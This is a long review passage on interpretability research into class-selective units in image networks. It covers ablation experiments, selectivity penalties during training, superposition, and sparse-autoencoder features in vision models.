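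Several of the researchers behind the first of these studies later challenged the idea that memorization is local. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found that after such removals, the model no longer copied a picture in response to its original prompt, but other inputs could still make it copy the picture. Different inputs that produced the same picture also led to different activations, and the two removal methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture.

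*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes a related distinction between removing the information a model needs to draw something and only steering the model away from drawing it. Ablating the 20 tree units may likewise not remove the information needed to draw trees in the church pictures. It leaves every later layer unchanged, including the weights that turn tree signals into leaves and branches, and the generator still draws nearly half of its usual tree pixels.

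## Whether networks need selective units at all

All the experiments described so far removed units from networks that had finished training. They can show whether a network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to learn such units to perform well. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training so that networks learned either more or less selectivity than they otherwise would.

A small example shows why use and need can come apart. Two imaginary networks sort images into four classes, A to D. In the first, each unit is active on one class and supplies that class's score. In the second, the four units are active on A and B, A and C, B and D, and C and D, and the score for a class is the sum of the two units that respond to it. An image from class A then scores 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, so both networks classify every image correctly. If a network guesses when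 scores are tied, removing one unit has these effects:

| Network | Selectivity index of each unit | Overall accuracy after removal | Damage to single classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class per unit | 1 | 81% | One class falls to 25% |
| Two classes per unit | 0.5 | 75% | Two classes fall to 50% |

The second network shows that the task doesn't require one-class units. The first network still depends on the ones it has, and no ablation of it could show that a network like the second was possible.

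### A training loss with a term for selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added the selectivity index to the loss that training minimizes:

loss = −Σ *y_c* log *ŷ_c* − *α* *μ*_SI.

The first term is the usual classification loss, where *y_c* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ_c* is the probability that the network gives to class *c*. In the second term, *μ*_SI is the network's mean selectivity,

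*μ*_SI = (1/*L*) Σ_l (1/*U_l*) Σ_u SI_u,

where *L* is the number of convolutional layers and *U_l* is the number of feature maps in layer *l*. Averaging within each layer first stops the deeper layers, which have more maps, from dominating the result.

*α* sets the direction and strength of the pressure. With *α* = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training tends to lower selectivity. A positive *α* rewards selectivity. The researchers left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective in any classifier.

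They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting they trained 20 networks from different random seeds. Lowering selectivity had these effects:

| Network | Mean selectivity without the penalty | Mean selectivity with it | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
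| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

Raising selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested, *α* = 0.1. At *α* = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

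Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two trivial explanations for this drop in accuracy. First, ResNet20 had more dead units when they rewarded selectivity, which could have reduced its capacity. But accuracy still collapsed when they used an activation function that prevents dead units by keeping a small slope for negative sums. Second, a unit can get a high selectivity index by being inactive on nearly every image. But in ResNet20 at *α* = 0.7, most units still responded to more than 80% of the images, and accuracy had already dropped by 5 points.

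The effect of the penalty also depended on depth. Applying it to only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Applying it to only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and lowered ResNet20's. Early layers therefore seem to need class selectivity least, which fits the ablation results for convolutional networks, where selective units in early layers mattered less than others.

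### How selective the networks were to begin with

Some of these reductions are less dramatic than they look. With 200 classes, a unit that responded equally to about 97 of them and not to the rest would have an index of 0.35, and one that responded equally to about 128 would have an index of 0.22. ResNet18's best result came from making broadly tuned units, on average, somewhat broader, so it is little evidence of what would happen to a network that lost its few most selective units.

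A layer can have a low mean index and still contain such detectors. If a layer of 512 feature maps has a mean index of 0.03, as many as 15 of them could have an index of 1, which is more than one for each class in CIFAR-10. This is a real possibility for VGG16, but it is much less likely for ResNet20 at its lowest selectivities. ResNet20's layers have at most 64 maps, so a mean of 0.01 is too low for even one map to have an index of 1.

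### Whether selectivity moved to mixtures of units

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its activations. Each unit would then look unselective, while fixed combinations of units remained as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

They first measured the distance between networks with canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty only rotated the activations, a penalized network should be about as close to an unpenalized one as to another penalized one. Instead, penalized networks were farther from unpenalized ones than from each other, at every penalty strength for ResNet20 and at every strength except the weakest for ResNet18. The gap widened as the penalty grew. So the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but this analysis can't show that the difference was in selectivity, because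 it registers other kinds of difference too.

In the other check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the hidden selectivity directly. For each layer, they searched for the set of mutually perpendicular mixtures of units with the highest mean selectivity. They fitted the mixtures on one set of images and measured their selectivity on another. The highest selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty became stronger, so mixtures had lost selectivity too.

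In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was about the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output protects these layers. In a residual network, each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged feature maps, so a network that classifies well must have mixtures of units there that separate the classes. In these layers, the penalty may therefore have moved selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, which is what the check was designed to detect.

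This check can also miss highly selective mixtures if there are only a few, because it averages over as many mixtures as the layer has units. In a wide layer, one such mixture per class would barely raise the average.

A network can also lower the index by adding a constant background to each unit's activation, which the next layer can subtract. The search for mixtures partly corrects for this because it subtracts each mixture's lowest value before computing the index, so background alone can't explain why recoverable selectivity fell. But a 20-fold cut in the index of single units could still reflect a smaller loss of class tuning if the network added background.

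### What "neither necessary nor sufficient" means here

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good performance. I would put most weight on the claim that it is not necessary, in the sense that these networks learned more selectivity than they needed. None of them reached zero selectivity without losing accuracy, and the output layer stayed selective throughout.

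In the penalty experiments, selectivity was "not sufficient" in the sense that increasing it didn't improve accuracy. This is a weaker finding than it sounds, because few people would have claimed that more selectivity must help. Bau and colleagues tested sufficiency in another sense when they kept only 20 units of a layer and found that the network could still recognize ski resorts. The penalty experiments don't bear on that result, which is about particular units in one trained network.

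The gain in ResNet18 also doesn't prove that selectivity had been holding the network back. An extra term in the loss can improve performance on new images simply by reducing overfitting, as a penalty on large weights does. The selectivity term also affected how long training took. ResNet18 needed about 35 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy without the term, and up to 51 with moderate pressure for or against selectivity. Testing a penalty of similar strength on some other property of the activations would show how much of the gain is specific to selectivity.

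The penalty also applies to classes, so it hardly affects edge detectors, whose class selectivity is low anyway. But it discourages a wheel unit that responds only to cars and trucks, because such a unit has a class selectivity index of 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure how well the units of their penalized networks matched visual concepts, so these networks may have kept many recognizable units.

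In a summary for general readers, Meta AI (2020) compared studying selective neurons to studying a car's exhaust to learn what propels it. It argued that if networks without cat neurons recognize cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This is reasonable advice for explaining how networks in general can recognize cats, but it doesn't follow for explaining a particular network that has a cat neuron. Removing 20 units from the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied eliminated nearly all its ability to recognize ski resorts, and that remains true even if another VGG-16 could learn the task without units like them.

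### Blurred images and deliberate attacks

Whether selectivity helps or harms also depends on the test images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and tested them on images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruption. ResNet18's average accuracy on these images rose from 13.5% to 17% at *α* = −2. ResNet18 improved on all 15 kinds of corruption, and the larger ResNet50 on 14. The benefit remained after they controlled for differences in accuracy on clean images.

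Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. As the attacks became stronger, networks with low selectivity lost accuracy faster than those with high selectivity. Selectivity made no clear difference on a third kind of test, which uses unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

Leavitt and Morcos traced the contrast to how changes in an image spread through the network. With low selectivity, small changes to the image affected units more consistently and altered the early layers in more independent directions. An attacker can search those directions for ones that change the answer, whereas blur or noise will seldom match one of these by chance. This explanation fits the measurements, but the researchers did not vary the number of directions separately from selectivity.

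They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks for robustness and measuring selectivity. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, lowered selectivity, while training on adversarial examples raised it. They describe the causation as running in both directions. However, both training methods change much else about a network, so something other than robustness may have caused the shifts in selectivity.

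### Selectivity in the first epochs of training

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why networks learn selectivity if they can do without so much of it. They studied the first few epochs (passes through the training images) of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules. It then dropped within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

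When the most selective channels were removed at different stages of training, the damage in the first and third modules was greater in the early epochs than later on. The pattern was less clear in the second module. In all three modules, removing channels at random did more damage at every stage, so even early in training the selective channels mattered less than the average channel.

The researchers also penalized selectivity in the first three modules, at a strength of *α* = −20, and varied when the penalty began:

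| Penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, never lifted | Much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From the start, lifted after four epochs | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1 or later | Almost none |

Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selective units are essential at the start of training and that those in the early layers of a trained network are left over from that period. They suggest that an untrained network is close to linear, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together, and the later layers use the earlier ones. Early and late layers did have unusually similar activations early in training.

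The word "essential" is too strong for these results. The network that missed the early peak recovered once the penalty was removed, so it didn't need the peak to reach normal accuracy. At *α* = −1, a penalty from the start made little difference. A very strong penalty may also harm an untrained network for reasons unrelated to class detectors. It acts before the network has learned anything useful, and the network can easily lower it by making units respond alike to every image. The networks penalized from the start predicted a few classes too often in the early epochs, which suggests that the penalty disrupted learning more generally.

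### Why selective units might arise anyway

Recent theory offers another reason for selectivity, based on keeping activity low. Suppose two features of an image, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each take the value −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Two units have to carry both features without negative activations, while keeping their total mean squared activation as low as possible. If each unit carries one feature, it needs an offset of 1, so its activations are 0 and 2, and the total for both units is 4. If the units instead carry the mixtures (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, which contain the same information, each needs an offset of √2, and the total is 6.

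So pressure to keep activations small favors giving each feature its own unit, even though mixtures would work equally well. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) applies this argument to the brain, where firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy, and likens this energy use to the penalties used in machine learning. The outputs of artificial units with the max(0, ·) activation can't be negative either.

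The advantage of separate units depends on which combinations of features occur. If one feature is always 0 whenever the other is −1 or 1, mixed units need a smaller offset and cost 2, compared with 3 for separate units. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) works out when missing combinations make mixed units better. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which every optimal network has the same units, differing only in their order.

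*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that non-negative activations and a limit on energy lead to units that each represent one variable, but that the best code becomes distributed when there are too few units for the variables. The proofs apply to optimal networks, which training may not produce. The variables are the underlying factors in the data, which are closer to "tree" or "bed" than to the classes in Leavitt and Morcos's penalty.

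Evidence from large trained models partly fits this account. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with matching activation patterns in independently trained models, including vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. The number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons had three to five times as many matches. The matching neurons were more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective.

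Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space, in which the features that most reduce a model's errors get their own neurons and the others share. This would also help explain why, in the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues, the units important to many classes matched visual concepts best. Selective units could then be a solution that training tends to find and that a network can use heavily, even when other solutions would give the same accuracy.

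### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) drew a wider lesson from the dispute in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, arguing that researchers too often trust appealing pictures and labels without testing whether these reflect how a network works. One of their two case studies is about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Some methods produce nearly the same map after all the network's weights have been replaced with random ones. The other case study is about single units. In it, they suggest that class selectivity may be a "red herring" and cover the ablation results for overall accuracy, but they don't discuss the damage to particular classes that Zhou and colleagues had reported.

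The paper shows how to sharpen a vague claim about selective units in steps:

| Strength | Claim |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function |
| Weak | If feature selectivity matters, networks should contain feature-selective neurons |
| Average | If it is necessary for the best accuracy, removing such neurons should lower accuracy |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity |

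A rival prediction to the strong version is that, if networks rely more on mixtures of units, removing a mixture selective for curves should do more damage than removing single curve units. Zhou and colleagues had compared units with random mixtures, a comparison more likely to favor units. The paper also cites *GAN Dissection* as a good example of a causal test.

By the paper's own reasoning, though, even the strong version doesn't test whether curve units are "necessary", because it relies on ablation, which can only show what a trained network uses. Testing that would require training networks without curve units and seeing whether they still recognized round objects.

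*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal methods now come closer to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set, and that their hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also names conditions that are still hard for these methods to meet, including a stable unit to intervene on and effects that researchers can predict.

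## What the experiments show about distributed representations

In a distributed representation, a pattern across many units carries the information, rather than any single unit. Several arrangements fit that description, and they respond differently to ablation. For example, removing a mixture of curve units may do more or less damage than removing one of them, depending on how the network stores curves.

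### Four ways to store a concept

Suppose that later layers detect beds from a weighted sum of activations. The sum is 1 when the picture shows a bed, and the network recognizes the bed if the sum is above 0.6. Four simple arrangements could produce that sum:

- One unit per concept: a single unit supplies the whole signal, so removing it lowers the sum to 0.
- Redundant units: several units each supply a full signal, and later layers ignore the excess. As with the duplicate bedroom units, an experimenter sees no effect until the last copy is gone.
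- A fixed mixture: twenty units each supply a twentieth of the signal. They also vary with other things, such as brightness, but these variations cancel in the sum. Removing one unit leaves about 0.95, and the sum falls below 0.6 only when nine are gone.
- Shared units: the same units serve many concepts. For example, four units can serve six concepts if each concept activates a different pair of units.

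If each concept in the shared example activates its two units at 1/√2, and its signal is the sum of those two activations divided by √2, then the signal is 1 when the concept is present. Another concept that shares one of those units produces a false signal of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the code works as long as only one concept appears at a time.

Removing one unit lowers the signals of the three concepts that use it to 0.5, and the network no longer recognizes any of them. Removing both units of a concept also halves the signals of four others. Removing only the concept's direction erases the concept but leaves the signals of those four at 0.75, so the network still recognizes them.

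| Arrangement | One unit removed | All the concept's units removed | The concept's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | Concept lost | Concept lost (same unit) | Concept lost (same unit) |
| Redundant units | No effect | Concept lost | Concept lost |
| Fixed mixture of 20 units | Signal falls to about 0.95 | Concept lost | Concept lost |
| Four units shared by six concepts | Three concepts lost | Five concepts lost | One concept lost |

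Removing the direction that represents a concept erases the concept however the network distributes it across units, so an experimenter can't infer the distribution from that result alone. The experimenter also has to remove single units for comparison and check the damage to other concepts.

### What the ablations rule out

The experiments most easily rule out an even spread of each class over a whole layer. Zhou and colleagues found that removing ten well-chosen units from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer lowered accuracy on a class by more than 40 points, while removing random sets had almost no effect. If the layer spread each class evenly over its 256 units, removing any ten would take away only about 4% of the signal. Their results also rule out complete redundancy for the classes whose accuracy fell most when a single unit was removed, such as "waterfall".

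Image generators don't follow a general rule of one unit per concept. Bau and colleagues found 65 units that matched sofas, and removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels. The evidence from classifiers is weaker because a class isn't a single concept. A picture of a ski resort usually shows snow, mountains and trees. A network with exactly one unit for each of these would also get gradually worse at recognizing ski resorts as those units were removed, so the 20 units that support that class need not be a distributed code for any single concept.

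The random directions that Zhou and colleagues removed can't rule out that each concept is a mixture of a small number of units, or that concepts share units. In a layer of 256 units, removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/256, or 0.4%, of a signal that lies along some other direction. If every concept were an even mixture of 20 units, removing one of those units would take away 5%, about 13 times as much, even though no concept had a unit of its own. A decisive test would remove the mixture that best matches a concept.

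### Random directions and their top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had proposed that individual units have no special status compared with random directions. For each unit they examined, they collected the held-out images that activated it most. They did the same for random directions, ranking the images by **v**·**a**, where **a** is the list of the layer's activations and **v** is a list of random weights. They compared the two sets of images by eye, first for a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and then for AlexNet.

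The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common with one another as the images for individual units did. In the digit network, one unit responded to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

The comparison between units and random directions used no score, and with digits it probably favours random directions. Images of the same digit tend to form a cluster in activation space. Along almost any direction, one of these clusters lies furthest out, so the top ten images out of 10,000 will often show the same digit in a similar style. The rotation test in *Network Dissection*, which scored whole activation maps, later showed a large difference between units and random mixtures.

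Szegedy and colleagues also did not remove anything from the network, so they tested only what directions respond to. If units and random directions mattered equally to the network's answers, removing either should do similar damage, but Zhou and colleagues found that it did not. The two groups may have studied different layers, however, since Szegedy's 2013 argument was about the last feature layer and Zhou's ablations were in convolutional layers.

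### How many filters a concept takes

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested learned mixtures instead of random ones. They ran the labelled images from *Network Dissection* through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts, they trained one weight per filter to predict which pixels show the concept:

*M* = σ(Σ *w_k* · 1[*A_k* > *T_k*]).

Here *A_k* is the activation of filter *k* at a given position, and *T_k* is the threshold it exceeds 0.5% of the time. The term 1[*A_k* > *T_k*] is 1 when the activation is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They also trained weights for 1,189 concepts to decide whether each concept appeared anywhere in the image.

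They compared each learned mixture with the best single filter on images that they had not used for training. The percentages show how often the mixture did at least as well:

| Convolutional layer | Outlining the concept | Recognizing that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Across several network designs trained with labels, the mixtures of filters did two to four times as well as the best single filter. In networks trained without labels, they did five to six times as well, which suggests that those networks spread concepts over more filters.

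Fong and Vedaldi found that the mixtures failed mostly on very small objects and on concepts with few examples, where the weights overfitted. Small objects are especially hard to outline in later layers, where the grid of activations is coarse. The decline in the outlining column therefore doesn't mean that deeper filters come closer to capturing a concept by themselves.

To find how many filters it takes to represent a concept, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights and trained new weights for them. In the fifth layer, outlining concepts worked best with 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognition came close to its best result with about 15 filters for scenes and up to 50 for most other kinds of concept.

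For objects, these numbers fit a representation spread over a small group of filters better than one confined to a single filter or spread evenly over 256. They are also close to 20, the number of units Bau and colleagues removed to make a classifier fail to recognize a scene. But trained weights can extract information that the network's later layers do not use, so the number of filters an observer needs may differ from the number the network uses.

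A single filter's match with a concept gives a reasonable first guess at whether the filter belongs to the learned mixture for that concept. From the third layer on, this match correlated significantly with the filter's weight in the mixture for about 80% of concepts, when negative weights were counted as zero.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that many concepts shared a best filter. About 15% of the first layer's filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing was unavoidable, since that layer had only one filter for every 10.7 concepts. The amount of sharing also depends on how narrowly the labels define concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which count as three concepts in the dataset but could count as one, "the torso of a farm animal".

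### Neurons with mixed tuning or none

Morcos and colleagues pointed out a parallel in neuroscience to the weak link between selectivity and importance. They cited work on neurons that carry information about many stimuli at once, including a 2013 paper by Rigotti and others on mixed selectivity. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of variables, so it may look poorly tuned to each one. Researchers could still accurately decode task information from populations of neurons with low individual selectivity.

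A small example shows why such neurons can be useful. Suppose that two features, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each take the value −1 or 1, and the correct answer depends on whether they match. A weighted sum *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ can't give the answer, because it averages 0 over the matching cases and also over the non-matching ones. A unit that responds to the product *s*₁*s*₂ gives the answer directly. Its average response doesn't depend on *s*₁ or on *s*₂, so any index based on averages would class it as unselective for both, even though a network that relied on it would fail without it.

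A unit can also matter without carrying any information of its own about the class, as in the two-unit example of Amjad and colleagues. Morcos and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Zylberberg, *Untuned but not irrelevant*, on the role of untuned neurons in sensory coding. For example, a unit A might output 1 for a bed and −1 otherwise, plus the brightness of the picture, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The sign of A alone classifies 69% of pictures correctly. If a unit B outputs only the brightness, the sign of A − B classifies every picture correctly. B has no tuning to beds, but removing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%.

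Here, removing one member of a mixture does far more damage than its share of the signal would suggest, because the brightness no longer cancels. Decoding experiments have the same limitation as *Net2Vec*, because they show that a population contains information but not whether the animal uses it.

### More concepts than units

Researchers found similar mixed units in artificial networks. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), a search for the image that most excites a unit produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the search started. Such units became known as polysemantic, and Olah and others discussed them in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on tracing computations through image classifiers. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), they are one of the main reasons for treating directions, rather than neurons, as the basic parts of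 a network.

Polysemantic units complicate the ablation results for single classes. Removing a unit that responds to both dogs and bathtubs could lower accuracy on both. If the experimenter records only the worst-affected class, as Zhou and colleagues did in their correlations, the unit will appear to be selective for that class alone. The full list of class accuracy drops would show both effects.

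In 2022 Elhage and others proposed superposition as an explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The example of four units with six concepts is a small case, where concepts that share a unit have an overlap of 0.5. Overlaps can be much smaller in wider layers. Two random directions in a layer of 256 units typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 1/√256, or 0.06.

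The small overlaps add up when many concepts appear together. If *k* other concepts are present, their false signals combine to roughly √(*k*/256). That is 0.125 for four concepts but 0.5 for 64, which would cause frequent errors. Superposition therefore works best when each picture contains only a few of the concepts the network can represent. Nonlinear steps, such as a threshold that small sums don't pass, help suppress the false signals.

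Rotating a layer can't separate overlapping features, because the rotated layer still has only as many directions as units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a larger set of directions from a layer's activations **x**:

**z** = max(0, *W*_enc **x** + **b**_enc), **x̂** = *W*_dec **z** + **b**_dec.

The entries of **z** are called features, and there are usually many more of them than units. Training makes the reconstruction **x̂** close to **x** while penalizing the total size of **z**, so only a few features should be active at a time. Each feature *k* has its own direction **d***_k*, a column of *W*_dec. Setting *z_k* to zero subtracts *z_k* **d***_k* from the reconstruction. An experimenter can therefore ablate a learned direction much as earlier researchers ablated a unit.

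### Removing learned directions from vision models

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied them to vision transformers and argued that explanations of vision models should be testable through controlled experiments. Experiments on single features have since given conflicting results.

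Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional classifier that recognized 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. An autoencoder expanded the 768 channels of the classifier's last feature stage into 8,192 features. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to match parts such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. For three of the eight, those patches all came from one family of aircraft.

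| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the region around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Zeroing the feature at every position | 0.098 | None |
| Zeroing a random feature at every position | 0.000 | None |

The classifier used these image regions but hardly depended on any one feature. Removing even the most important one, a feature specific to the Boeing 747, lowered the score by only 0.237. Redundant features or a wide mixture of features would produce this result, so learning new directions had not produced one indispensable direction per concept. Sharma did not remove groups of related features, which could have shown whether others compensated for the missing one. The random control is also weak, because most features should be inactive on any given patch, and zeroing an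 inactive feature changes nothing.

*SALVE* (2025) reports the opposite result for a vision transformer. Suppressing the dominant feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left accuracy on other classes intact. The same method could reduce accuracy to near zero for every class tested. The strength of its intervention is adjustable, and the strength needed varied widely between classes, so it isn't directly comparable with setting a feature to zero. The features also differ, because *SALVE* targets the one that dominates a whole class, while most of Sharma's matched parts of an aircraft, which the network could still identify from other parts.

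In a model that combines vision and language, several features together seem to represent each class. *Line of Sight* (2025) took directions that steer the model between ImageNet classes and rebuilt them from autoencoder features. As few as 20 features steered the model about as well as the original direction. These features activated on images of the appropriate classes, so they were individually interpretable.

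Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, come closer to comparing learned directions with units. They studied a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Instead of training the autoencoder only on activations, they also trained one on each channel's *contribution* to the network's top score. The simplest estimate of a contribution is

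*h_j* · ∂*y*/∂*h_j*,

where *h_j* is the unit's activation and *y* is the output. To a first approximation, this is how much *y* would fall if the unit's activation were zero. Melander and colleagues used a refinement called Integrated Gradients, which sums the effect over several steps.

The autoencoder grouped channels into modes, which are patterns of channels that contribute together. Modes correlated better with ImageNet classes than single channels did, even though the autoencoder never received the class labels. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and largely preserved accuracy on others. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations, and eliminating a class required removing fewer channels.

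This is good evidence that groups predict behaviour better than the responses of single channels. Part of the advantage of contributions is built in, however, because a contribution already estimates what ablation will do. Melander and colleagues also removed channels rather than the learned directions, so their ablations show that the modes are a good guide to choosing groups of units. Bau and colleagues achieved something similar by ranking units by how much their removal damaged a class. The method also worked on a vision transformer, but ablation was less effective there.

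Other group ablations have had large effects in transformers. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the components linked to a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random components. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) studied a transformer trained on neural recordings rather than images. Removing autoencoder features tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern reduced the decoding of that orientation specifically. The paper reports that the original, more entangled activations did not allow such precise interventions.

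### Whether the learned directions are the right ones

A learned feature can mislead researchers in the same way as a unit. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the place where a feature is active often differs from the part of the picture that activates it, because each patch's activations in a transformer draw on information from the entire image. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face. Labels based only on the most active patches would therefore predict the wrong effects.

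Researchers also lack an agreed way to tell whether an autoencoder's features are interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from research on language models. A language model is given captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each, and generates a description of what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Chiaburu and colleagues also checked the approach in a study with human participants.

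Standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features are active, did not correlate with this score or with one another. An autoencoder's features may therefore not match human concepts even if it reconstructs a layer almost perfectly, as Sharma's did with 99.8% of the variance explained. Chiaburu and colleagues also list several studies that found the learned features unstable or fragile. If a second autoencoder trained on the same layer learns different features, it is hard to regard either set as the network's own parts.

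*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests language-model features by ablating those most relevant to each class and checking whether a classifier for that class loses accuracy while classifiers for other classes keep theirs. A similar test in an image classifier could compare the best single unit for a class with the best learned feature, after matching the size of the two changes. Sharma did not ablate single channels for comparison, and Melander and colleagues removed channels in groups, so neither experiment measures whether one learned direction predicts behaviour better than one unit.
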